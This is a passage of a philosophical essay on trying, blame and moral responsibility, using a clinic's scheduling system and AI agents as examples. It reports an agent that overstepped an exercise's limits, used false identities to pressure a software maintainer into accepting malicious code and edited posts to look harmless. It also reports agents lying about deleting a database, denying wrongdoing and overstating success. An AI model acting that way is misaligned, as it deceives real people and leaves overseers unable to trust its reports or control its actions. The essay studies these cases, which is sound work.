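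Bratman takes the opposite view of intentions, holding that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should not be irrational to intend both. The two positions are compatible because intentions and obligations have different sources. You can usually revise your own intentions until they fit into one plan. But obligations often come from other people, who may not know about each other, and you can't always cancel one just because it has become inconvenient.

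In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a moral code can lead to dilemmas and still be consistent. She held that a set of rules is consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The players get stuck when a high red card meets a low black one, but with a lucky shuffle that never happens, so the rules are consistent. Marcus thought that guilt can be fitting for people caught in a moral dilemma, and that it is useful because it gives them a reason to avoid similar conflicts in future. She said we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that we can meet all our obligations. For the clinic, that might mean checking next year's targets against the overtime budget before announcing them.

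Critics accept that people feel bad after such choices, but Philippa Foot objected that feeling guilty doesn't prove that someone did wrong. Williams's own lorry driver feels terrible about a death that was not his fault. The duty to make amends may not prove wrongdoing either. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress has done the right thing, and should feel some compunction but not shame. They still have a duty to make it up to whoever they let down. Ross could explain this duty without saying that breaking the promise was wrong, because the promise was one consideration among several and still counts when others outweigh it.

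The critics seem to be right that guilt is too strong for most cases like the clinic's. If the manager did everything anyone could reasonably ask, it is hard to see why the manager should feel guilty. But Williams, Marcus and Ross could all agree that the clinic owes the patient in B something. It could start with an explanation and, if the case is urgent, help find an earlier appointment elsewhere.

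A missed goal leaves a remainder only if the organisation owed someone the goal, or at least a proper effort to reach it. If the manager had privately hoped to reach 20 days and told nobody, the miss might be disappointing, but no patient could complain about it. If every missed goal left a remainder, an organisation could create new obligations for itself just by writing down more ambitious targets.

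### Measuring blame

If the system had used the 60/40 split instead, the mean wait would have been 22 days, a day shorter than under the 40/60 split, but patients in B would have waited 26 days on average. Demand varies, so suppose the chance of B's wait going over 25 days was 0.9 under 60/40 and 0.3 under 40/60. If B's wait did go over 25 days, how much would the choice of 60/40 be to blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a formula for questions like this. It compares the act someone chose, *a*, with an alternative, *a′*. The first step is to find how much more likely the choice made the bad outcome:

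δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a′*))

For the clinic, δ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The next step reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more:

blame = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an act, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option. For example, suppose Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life, and does nothing. He raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but saving Tom had such a high cost that Bob's blame under the formula can be close to zero.

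The mean wait is one day longer with the 40/60 split than with the 60/40 split. If we measure cost by the mean wait, the blame is therefore 0.6 × (*N* − 1) / *N*, which is 0.45 when *N* is 4.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, the cost is a burden on the person who acts, such as danger, effort or time, though they leave it partly to whoever builds the model to decide what counts as a cost. In the clinic, the fairer split would burden patients. Switching from 60/40 to 40/60 would make people in A wait four days longer and people in B two days less. It is reasonable to take this into account, but the interests of patients in A help to justify the 60/40 split, whereas the danger to Bob excuses him.

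Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. A larger *N* means cost matters less, so the same 60/40 choice gets a blame of 0.3 if *N* is 2 and 0.57 if *N* is 20. If *N* is just above 1, the blame almost disappears. A manager facing criticism would want a small *N*, and patients in B would want a large one. The directors should therefore choose *N* before anyone knows how the waits turned out, and should not leave the choice to whoever will face the blame.

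*N* also depends on which options are considered. *N* = 4 works if the clinic compares only these two splits. If it considers every way of dividing 100 hours, the mean wait ranges from 20 to 25 days, so costs reach 5 days and *N* has to be larger than 5. With *N* = 6, the comparison between 60/40 and 40/60 gives a blame of 0.5. Adding an option that nobody would seriously choose can therefore raise the blame for a choice that has not changed, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the second decimal place.

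The probabilities can be the ones the agent should have had, rather than the ones it believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor this way if he sincerely thought a drug was safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. Likewise, a manager who never looked at the records for district B can't escape blame by saying the long wait was a surprise.

They treat praise differently, by comparing what someone did with a default such as doing nothing. This explains an oddity in the original case. The 30/70 split cut the mean wait by 6.5 days compared with doing nothing, but the wait was still half a day longer than under the best available split. The manager could deserve both praise for the improvement and criticism for the extra half day, without subtracting one from the other.

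Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a competing definition, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if its act actually caused that outcome. Suppose the clinic uses the 60/40 split but demand happens to fall, and patients in B wait 24 days. On Beckers's view, nobody is responsible for a wait of over 25 days, because no such wait occurred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure still gives 0.45, because it depends only on what the agent could have known beforehand. The disagreement resembles the one about the two assassins, although Beckers is defining responsibility for an outcome, which he treats as weaker than blame.

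The definitions also differ on outcomes that would have happened anyway. Each of ten soldiers in a firing squad may be certain that the others will kill the prisoner. No soldier's shot changes the chance of death, so δ is 0 for all of them, and nobody is to blame under the formula. Beckers finds this unacceptable and adds a condition for cases in which an agent could not have lowered the chance of the outcome but could have lowered the chance of causing it. A soldier who could have refused to fire meets this condition, and is responsible if the shot helped to kill the prisoner.

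Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar difficulty with fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. Each can truthfully say that the stock would have collapsed even if he had not fished. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, who could certainly have acted differently, and then dividing the blame among the members. They leave open how to divide it. The same problem arises if the clinic's directors, its manager and its software supplier each say that the others had already made the shortfall certain.

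Beckers's degree of responsibility makes no allowance for the downsides of the alternatives, which makes a large difference when goals conflict. Suppose the clinic can split overtime between A and B 60/40, 40/60 or 0/100, and there is no chance of a wait over 25 days in B if B gets all of it. Beckers compares the agent's act with the option that makes the bad outcome least likely, which here is 0/100. If the 60/40 split does cause the long wait, the degree of responsibility is therefore at least 0.9. The comparison leaves out the 30-day wait that patients in A would face under 0/100.

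With *N* = 4, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives 0.9 × (4 − 3) / 4, or about 0.23, for the comparison with 0/100, because that split adds 3 days to the mean. The comparison with 40/60 still gives 0.45. Their degree of blame is the highest figure from any comparison, so it remains 0.45.

Beckers leaves cost out on purpose, because he thinks it belongs in a later account of blame. His measure could help identify who has to explain a long wait in B. But almost every choice between conflicting goals makes some bad outcome more likely than it had to be, so treating his measure as a measure of blame would mean blaming people for nearly every trade-off they made.

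## Whether an AI system can try, and be blamed for failing

A dog that leaps at a sausage on a table and smashes a plate was trying to get the sausage, but few people would say it deserves blame for the plate. A father who forgets to collect his son from school may deserve blame although he wasn't trying to do anything wrong. Trying and blameworthiness can occur separately in machines too. If the clinic's directors find that their scheduling system tried to reach a mean wait of 20 days, they still have to ask whether it makes sense to blame the system for missing that target by 3.5 days.

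### What a machine would need in order to try

Whether a machine can try depends largely on whether it can intend. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and leaves a window open, and the boiler runs all night but the room never gets above 17. Most theories of trying don't support saying that the heating tried and failed, natural as that description would be. Nothing in a thermostat resembles O'Shaughnessy's act of will, and Ludwig and Yaffe both require an intention. Ruben's conditional requires that the agent would have succeeded intentionally, so it isn't enough that the room would have reached 20 degrees with the window shut. Without the word "intentionally", a ball would be trying to reach the bottom of a hill whenever a rock stopped it halfway. Adams and Mele's process could perhaps take place in a machine, but someone would still have to say which processes count.

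*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way engineers can apply to artificial agents. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have done just as well with some other action that was certain to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. An agent can also intend the means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were certain to turn up.

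More formally, let π be the plan the agent follows, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and *U* the agent's score. The agent intends the outcome *Y* if, for some π′,

expected *U* under π ≤ expected *U* under π′, with *Y* fixed at the value π gives it

and *Y* includes nothing unnecessary. *Y* can be several outcomes together, since Alice might give to charity for three reasons, none of which would have been enough alone. The rule against unnecessary outcomes excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

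To intend an outcome, an agent also has to believe it can influence that outcome. Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition lacks this condition. If a mild winter brought the clinic's mean wait down to 20 days, the system would not have intended that part of the improvement.

Suppose a version of the clinic's system adds the mean wait to a quarter of the difference between the districts' waits and chooses the plan with the lowest total. With 100 hours of overtime, it makes the waits equal at about 23.3 days, for a total of 23.3. Giving all the overtime to A would reduce the mean to 20 but add 5 for the difference, for a total of 25. If the difference were certain to be zero whatever the system did, giving all the overtime to A would produce a total of 20 and beat the chosen plan, so the system intended the districts to be equal. It also intended the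 shorter mean, because if the mean were certain to be 23.3 days without any overtime, a plan with no overtime would do just as well.

It is less clear that the system intended a mean of 20 days. Under this definition, agents can intend only what their plan has some chance of causing according to their own model of the world. Long shots count, and so do attempts that fail because the model was wrong. If the system's forecast gave 20 days no chance, it intended to shorten the wait but did not intend to reach the target. If it overestimated the effect of an hour of overtime and gave 20 days some chance, it may have intended to reach the target and failed. The directors could begin to find out by looking at the forecast the system used. (If Holguín and Lederman are right that people can try to do what they know is impossible, even a system that forecast 23 days might have been trying for 20.)

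### Testing intention from behaviour

Many AI systems don't produce a forecast that anyone can read, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their test, in which someone makes an outcome certain and watches whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always finds the best plan and switches plans only when it gains from switching, though real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

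One example is a program that plays the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. It kept to its old route even with the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many places, did change its behaviour. The original program made no attempt to get the coin, however well it played, so when it finishes a level without the coin, it is more like the would-be runner who never ran the mile than those who ran it too slowly.

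Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

A thermostat seems to pass this test too, because it switches the boiler off if someone lights a stove that keeps the room at 20 degrees. Strictly, the system must change its policy, meaning its whole rule for responding to circumstances, and a thermostat follows one rule throughout. But a language model also applies a fixed set of numbers to whatever text it receives. Ward and colleagues count a clear change in the meaning of GPT-4's answers as a change of policy, and by that standard switching off a boiler should probably count as well. They accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think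 it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

An agent built on a language model differs from a thermostat most clearly when its usual means fail. If a window is open, a thermostat can only keep the boiler running, while an agent can look for another route to the same goal. Some current agents are very persistent in looking for one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Incident Report* in August 2026. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted outside the exercise against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent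 edited what it had posted to make it look harmless and considered carrying on under a new name.

AISI attributes this partly to the agent's persistence and partly to the task's difficulty. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. But in some runs it went outside those limits even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

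Most of this persistence came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs. Those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Agents can also give up too soon, as some did in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*.

Still, it is hard to describe the most serious run without saying that the agent was trying to get its change accepted. The agent would have had no use for the false identities if the maintainer had been certain to accept the change, so under Ward and colleagues' definition it intended acceptance as a means of finishing the exercise. Someone who denies that goal-directedness is an objective measure could reply that this is only the description that fits best, though it fits the agent much better than it fits a thermostat.

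Software can log every step, but the amount of logged activity is a poor measure of how hard a system tried. An agent can spend three hours repeating one mistake, while a better agent finishes in ten minutes. As with a human clerk, it is more useful to ask what the system left undone. If the clinic's system never compared the 30/70 split with any other, it did not search very hard, no matter how long it ran.

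### Whose goal the system pursues

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that advanced systems are agents in a minimal sense: they are distinct from their surroundings, act in them on their own, and follow a goal or norm. They can also set sub-goals, but Popa argues that these serve goals that people chose. An animal's goals, such as survival, come from its biology, whereas an app that monitors mental health is pursuing its designers' goal when it urges a distressed user to seek help. Popa concludes that only people are morally responsible for what such systems do.

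Human goals help explain why a result counts as a failure. If a planetary rover teaches itself new ways to explore and then falls into a hole, it has failed because people sent it there to keep exploring. Popa also discusses a toy robot that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. The robot may have entertained the child, as its designers wanted, but it broke another norm, that toys should be safe.

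A goal might belong to a system even if somebody else supplied it. A clerk who shortens a waiting list because the directors asked for it is still trying to shorten it. In the CoinRun case, nobody gave the program its goal of reaching the end of the level, since its designers wanted it to collect the coin. The designers may well be responsible, as Popa could answer, for choosing training levels that taught it the wrong thing, but that does not make the program's goal theirs.

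### A ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can themselves deserve blame. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning around would take time, and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, does the same thing for the same reason. If we call Travis ruthless, it seems we should call Tesber ruthless too.

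Altehenger and colleagues use Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account of caring to answer a possible objection, that Travis really doesn't care about the man while Tesber only behaves as if it doesn't care. On this account, caring about something means wanting it for its own sake, and an agent is blameworthy if it acts as it does because it wants something bad for its own sake or doesn't want something good. Tesber drives on because it has no desire to avoid killing people.

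But can a taxi want anything? Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of desire:

- **Disposition:** wanting something is a tendency to do whatever seems likely to bring it about. Tesber has such a tendency towards profit.
- **Function:** a desire is a state whose job is to cause behaviour of that kind. Evolution gives animals such states, and designers or training can give them to machines.
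- **Reward:** wanting something is having a learning system that treats it as a reward. If a dancer's partner smiles when he makes the right step, he becomes more likely to repeat it, which means that he wants the smile. Reinforcement learning works in a similar way.
- **Feeling:** wanting something is a tendency to feel pleasure or displeasure about it. Machines may not qualify, although nobody knows which physical properties feelings depend on.

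Arpaly and Schroeder prefer the reward theory, which does not fit language models well. Tesber might keep learning as it drives, but developers usually stop adjusting a language model before releasing it. The theory might then imply that the model had desires during training and lost them on release, even though it still pursues the same things. The disposition theory avoids this result, but it makes desires much easier to have.

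The missing desire must also explain what the agent did. Rain would have saved a failed harvest, and so would aliens who give every creature eternal life, but only the lack of rain explains the failure, because only rain could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire to avoid killing people, because its designers could have programmed one. Toddlers and dogs could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so on this account they are not to blame for lacking it.

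This has the odd result that Tesber's blameworthiness depends on what its designers could have done. Suppose two taxis run people over for the same reason, but the designers could easily have changed only one of them. It is hard to see why that taxi should be more ruthless than the other. If the designers left out an easy improvement, that seems more like a reason to criticise them than the taxi. Altehenger and colleagues allow that the designers may also be blameworthy.

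Altehenger and colleagues have in mind a mild form of blame, which consists of thinking badly of an agent and disapproving of what it did. It doesn't require resentment or justify punishment, and it resembles Mason's detached blame. They think that blaming a machine in this way can register a protest, show which values the speaker holds and start a conversation about what the machine did. A critic might say that blame could do all this even if the machine weren't blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that the blame would then be useful but unfitting, like laughing at a joke that isn't funny.

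If machines can deserve only this kind of blame, they have little need for excuses. A clerk may say "I tried" to protect a job or reputation, but a scheduling system has nothing comparable to lose. The directors would still want to know whether the system tried, to help them decide whether to repair it or change its targets.

### Consciousness, understanding and manipulation

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms have no desires and no quality of will because they cannot feel pleasure or pain. Altehenger and colleagues reject this. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler also argues that moral agency does not require consciousness.

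Whether consciousness matters seems to depend on the kind of blame. Someone could reasonably call Tesber ruthless without knowing whether it feels anything. But if blaming someone means demanding remorse, it makes little sense to blame a system that can't feel any. A language model can write a moving apology, but it learned to write from text that contains many apologies, so its apology is poor evidence of remorse.

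In the thesis, Semler still denies that existing AI systems are moral agents. Semler holds that language models and reinforcement-learning systems have no mental states, so they cannot act intentionally, and that they do not respond to moral reasons or have moral understanding. A system with no mental states has no desires, so if Semler is right about mental states, Altehenger and colleagues are wrong about Tesber, at least if Tesber resembles today's systems.

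The thesis dates from January 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. When an agent changes tactics each time someone blocks it, it is harder to deny that machines have anything like intentions, but there is still little reason to think they have moral understanding. The agent in AISI's exercise edited its posts to look harmless, so it could apparently predict what would make people suspicious, but a con artist can do the same without seeing anything wrong with deceiving people.

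Altehenger and colleagues can reply that their kind of blame doesn't require moral understanding. They note that several philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. A man who hurts people for fun is cruel even if he has never understood why he shouldn't.

Semler draws a related distinction between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents who can be responsible for what they do. A future AI system might be able to act wrongly but not be responsible for it. If such a system harmed someone, there might be a real responsibility gap. In Semler's view, existing systems leave no such gap because they can't act wrongly, though people might act wrongly by relying on them.

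Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people. Engineers choose a robot's goals and values, and the robot can't get rid of them, so Hakli and Mäkelä think it is not fit to be responsible for what it does. Altehenger and colleagues answer that an agent's history might make punishment unfair and still not change what the agent is like. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, he would still be ruthless. Watson drew the same distinction about a criminal who had an abusive childhood.

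This seems right as long as blame means only a bad opinion and some disapproval. The objection is also weaker for systems whose goals nobody chose. A manipulator intends the victim to have certain values, but nobody intended the CoinRun program to ignore coins. Its goal came from an accident of training, much as some human traits come from accidents of upbringing.

*Sinful AI* (Wilby, 2023) reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Altehenger and colleagues. It suggests that an AI system might be sensitive to harm and able to deliberate about means without being able to have its own ends. Such a system could be answerable and accountable for its actions, but the actions would not be attributable to it. The disagreement is largely about whether goals that come from designers or training can be a system's own.

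Wilby's conclusion is harder to accept for a system like the clinic's. The system might give reasons for its timetable when asked, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with how it made the timetable. The manager could switch it off for performing badly, but that seems closer to replacing a faulty boiler than to holding someone accountable.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible and asks what blame is for. The purposes Gogoshin surveys include discouraging bad behaviour, making people more sensitive to moral reasons and getting a wrongdoer to feel remorse. Remorse requires a wrongdoer who can feel something. Developers can discourage bad behaviour in an AI system, and perhaps produce something like sensitivity to moral reasons, by retraining it, but they can do that without blaming it.

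### Following weights or showing disregard

Suppose the clinic's system puts a weight of 0.16 on the difference between the districts. It gives every hour of overtime to A, and patients in B still wait 30 days. One patient there complains that the system doesn't care about B, and the developer replies that it was only following its weights.

Both could be right. People who show disregard for others often care about them a little, but not enough. Altehenger and colleagues note that Tesber, strictly speaking, lacks a strong enough desire to avoid killing people. In a scheduling system, the equivalent might be a weight that is too low. If so, "it was only following its weights" would be no better a defence than "he was only following his priorities".

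But the waiting times are a poor guide to how much weight the system gives to B. A system with a weight of 0.17 would have made the waits equal. These systems differ so little that calling one callous and the other fair would be strange.

A better test would change what is at stake. Suppose the clinic enters into the system's records that many patients in B have symptoms that need urgent investigation. If the system moves overtime to B, it is responding to something about the patients. But a system that adds up only waits and differences will carry on as before, because its sum doesn't include urgency. It seems wrong to say that this system disregards the patients' symptoms, since disregarding something normally requires some awareness of it. Whoever left urgency out of the sum is a better candidate for the criticism.

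Altehenger and colleagues' account seems to make the simple scheduling program blameworthy, if such a program can have desires at all. The program lacks a desire to help people who are seriously ill, its developer could easily have added one, and with that desire it would have acted differently. Much other software would be blameworthy too, because most programs that pursue a goal lack some good desire that a developer could have added.

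The criticism is more plausible for a language-model agent. Suppose the agent writes in its notes that patients in B may be seriously harmed, then gives all the overtime to A to reduce the mean wait. It has at least represented the reason it failed to act on. Even then, the manager may have told it to put the mean wait first. A human clerk who followed that instruction without objecting would deserve some blame, but partly because we expect clerks to know when to object.

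Behaviour alone may not show whether a system ignored a goal or failed to notice that the goal was at stake. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that explained how to make an explosive, it did, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how. Applied naively, their test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because it refused once that outcome was certain.

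They give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case it gave the information away unintentionally. Or it may have recognised the text all along but weighed helpfulness against harmlessness differently once the explosive had a name, in which case it may have given the information away intentionally. Ignorance would be at least a partial excuse, but giving too little weight to a known danger would not. A tester could ask the model in a separate conversation what the text describes. If the model couldn't identify the subject, that would support the excuse. A correct answer would show only that it could recognise the text, not that it did so while translating.

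### Whether a system can bear a moral remainder

Could the scheduling system bear any of the moral remainder when a patient in B waits 24 days instead of the 20 the clinic promised?

Williams holds that an obligation, like a desire, can persist after someone chooses against it, and a machine's goal can persist in a similar way. Suppose the system has limited the difference to 2 days by accepting a longer mean wait, and the directors then find another 15 hours of overtime. If the system immediately uses those hours to cut the mean wait from 23 days to 22, the goal it sacrificed was still affecting what it did. A system that recorded the target as missed and stopped pursuing it would leave the extra hours unused.

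But a system can keep pursuing a goal without keeping any record of the people who lost out. If it plans each week afresh, it treats a patient who has already waited four days too long the same as everyone else. A developer could make it record every broken promise and move those patients up the queue for their next appointment. Many patients would probably prefer this to an expression of regret. The system would still be tracking the clinic's obligation, because the clinic made the promise.

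Regret is harder for a machine than repayment. A person who regrets letting someone down has to recognise that they did so, and keeping a tally of late appointments isn't the same as recognising that. Semler argues that even a genuine artificial moral agent could not play certain roles in the moral community if it weren't conscious. Regretting what happened to the patient may be one of those roles. But Marcus saw guilt as useful for preventing similar conflicts, and a machine can help do that without feelings. It could warn the manager that next year's targets would take 145 hours.

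### An attempt that a maintainer stopped

The agent that tried to get malicious code into a software project failed because a maintainer refused to approve the code. In that respect, the case resembles Bruno's missed shot. If a machine's conduct can express ill will, the maintainer's refusal does not seem to make the agent's will any better. Someone who thinks that luck changes only the scope of responsibility would say that the agent is responsible for less but is no less blameworthy.

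On Altehenger and colleagues' account, the question would be whether the agent deceived people because it lacked a strong enough desire not to. The same model stayed within the limits of the exercise in 34 of its 43 runs, which suggests that it could easily have acted differently. But it may not have faced the same obstacles or opportunities in those runs. The model might also have some concern for honesty that gives way when a task is hard enough, as it does in some people.

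We would also need to know what the agent believed. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was and the crash was an accident. Similarly, if the agent took the maintainer for a character in a simulated exercise, it did not intend to deceive a real person. We don't usually think badly of people who lie in a game where everyone expects lies.

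AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. The agent's attempts to make its posts look harmless don't show that it understood this, because a simulated maintainer might object to malicious code too. A person who suspected that the target was real and carried on anyway would be reckless. Before calling the agent reckless, investigators would want to find signs in its records that it had considered that the target might be real.

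Popa would focus on the people who ran the exercise. AISI set the task, gave the agents open access to the internet and did not specifically tell them to avoid deceiving people. It accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. But nobody at AISI gave the agent the goal of deceiving a maintainer. Popa could call this a sub-goal and hold people responsible for failing to rule it out, and AISI now says that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to act outside its remit. That is a good reason to criticise the design of the exercise, but it doesn't put the agent's conduct beyond criticism, just as an employer's carelessness doesn't make it wrong to criticise a dishonest employee.

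On Semler's view, the comparison with an employee fails because existing systems don't act intentionally. The agent's messages would be mere behaviour, and only a person or an organisation could have wronged the maintainer. This view has some appeal because indignation at a program seems odd, but the blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend doesn't include indignation. Disapproval of the agent seems reasonable if it knew that it was deceiving a real person, and much less reasonable if it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. The agent earns no credit for failing in either case, because the maintainer's caution kept the code out.

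## How unmet trade-offs are reported and assessed

A patient in the clinic's slower district waits 24 days for an appointment and knows the clinic was aiming for closer to 20. The patient can't see that the three targets conflicted, that another timetable would have cut the mean wait by another half day, or who approved the timetable the clinic used. Even the directors may struggle to work this out a year later if nobody wrote it down. Some rules for AI therefore call for organisations to record their trade-offs, and some researchers are training AI systems to report their own shortfalls.

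### What organisations must record

In April 2019 an expert group that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented guidelines for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, among them human oversight, robustness, privacy, fairness and accountability. These can conflict. For example, a system may need more personal data to become more accurate, which leaves people with less privacy. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, from an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, restates what the guidelines ask for in such cases:

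1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
2. If they conflict, acknowledge the trade-off and evaluate the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
3. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, do not go ahead with the system in that form.
4. Explain the decision and document it.
5. Keep reviewing the decision, and change the system if necessary.

Whoever makes the decision is accountable for how they made it.

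Suppose the clinic's directors insist on a mean wait of 20 days with 100 hours of overtime. They can achieve this only by giving every hour to district A, which leaves patients in B waiting 30 days. If the directors find that unacceptable, they should not run the system with those settings. The guidelines rule out only the unacceptable settings, so the directors could still run the system with more overtime or a longer target wait.

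But the guidelines don't provide a test of what is acceptable. One director might argue that the plan harms nobody, since patients in B wait no longer than before. Another might reply that a clinic serving two districts can't spend everything on one of them. Both could document their reasoning well. The guidelines are also voluntary, and the accompanying checklist, which the expert group published in 2020, is a self-assessment. In Bovens's terms, an organisation that completes and files it has at most supplied information, and nobody has yet held it to account.

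The EU's AI Act made part of this compulsory. The developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and show it to the authorities on request. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Annex IV*, the documentation must cover what the developer designed the system to optimise, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. It must also record decisions about trade-offs, but only those concerning the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

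This requirement is narrower than the guidelines. If the firm that built the clinic's system gave up some accuracy for a simpler forecasting method whose output staff could interpret, it would have to record that trade-off, because the Act has requirements about both accuracy and interpretability. It would not have to record that the clinic's manager accepted a longer mean wait in order to keep the districts equal. Those targets are the clinic's, and the firm may never hear of them. An inspector might learn from the file that the system gives the difference between districts a weight of 0.17 by default, but not why this clinic kept the default.

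Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, the developer must remove or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as is technically feasible, and use other controls where it can't remove them. The measures must also strike an appropriate balance when the Act's requirements affect one another. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves unclear who judges this, though in practice the developer will usually do so first. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to interpret the phrase through older principles of risk regulation, including the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In British safety law, that means an employer can stop reducing a risk once the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the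 benefit.

A shortfall is different from a residual risk. The clinic missed its target by 3.5 days, but patients with routine appointments may not have been harmed. It could also meet all three targets and still be dangerous, for instance if someone with urgent symptoms waited 19 days. Article 9 would require the developer to consider that patient, but a report on the targets might never mention the case.

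The part of Article 9 that would help most with unmet trade-offs is the requirement that developers test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. In the earlier example, a 40/60 split of overtime between A and B carried a 30% chance that the wait in B would exceed 25 days. If the developer had set a limit of 20% before testing, it would have to report a failure. If it could set the limit after seeing the results, it might be tempted to decide that 30% was acceptable.

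None of these duties applies yet. The rules for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including many used in employment, education and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

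Routine scheduling probably doesn't make the clinic's system high-risk, although Annex III does list emergency patient triage. The system might still qualify because of how it treats staff, since Annex III also lists systems that allocate work based on people's individual behaviour or traits. If the system learned to offer overtime to staff who rarely refuse it, the developer might have to document its trade-offs.

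Documents written before a system goes into use soon become outdated if the system keeps learning or the clinic keeps changing its settings. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a format for this problem called Reward Reports. A Reward Report records what a learning system optimises and why, who deployed it, whom it affects and how those people can object. It also includes a changelog and a list of events that should trigger an update. For the clinic, one trigger might be a mean wait that exceeds the target by more than two days for two months in a row. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

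The format separates the measures included in the reward from those that people only monitor, and requires developers to explain why the monitored ones are not in the reward. This could have helped the clinic whose system added up waits and differences but had no information about urgency, because the developer would have had to explain the omission, or at least notice it. But a Reward Report describes what the developer rewarded, and a system can learn to pursue something else. For example, the CoinRun program would still have run past the coin even if a report had accurately stated that the reward was for reaching it.

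### Reports by the system itself

The manager could also ask the system how it did, but AI systems sometimes give false answers. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) mentions press reports that the Replit coding agent lied about deleting the entrepreneur's database when he questioned it. It also cites a finding that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually kept denying it had done anything wrong when researchers asked it follow-up questions. An agent can also overstate its success without deception, as some agents in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* may have done when they checked their work poorly and stopped early. Better training for honesty might fix the denials, but it would not by itself teach an agent to check its work.

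OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one kind of training for honesty. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its leading models, to produce a second output about its main answer. OpenAI calls this output a confession. The procedure is:

1. The model answers the user in the normal way.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
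3. The model lists all the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones.
4. It gives a verdict on each one, with its evidence.
5. It lists anything that was ambiguous or needed a difficult judgement.

During training, a separate model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its verdicts are accurate and it states every uncertainty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so if the model cheated on the task, admitting it can raise the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the answer.

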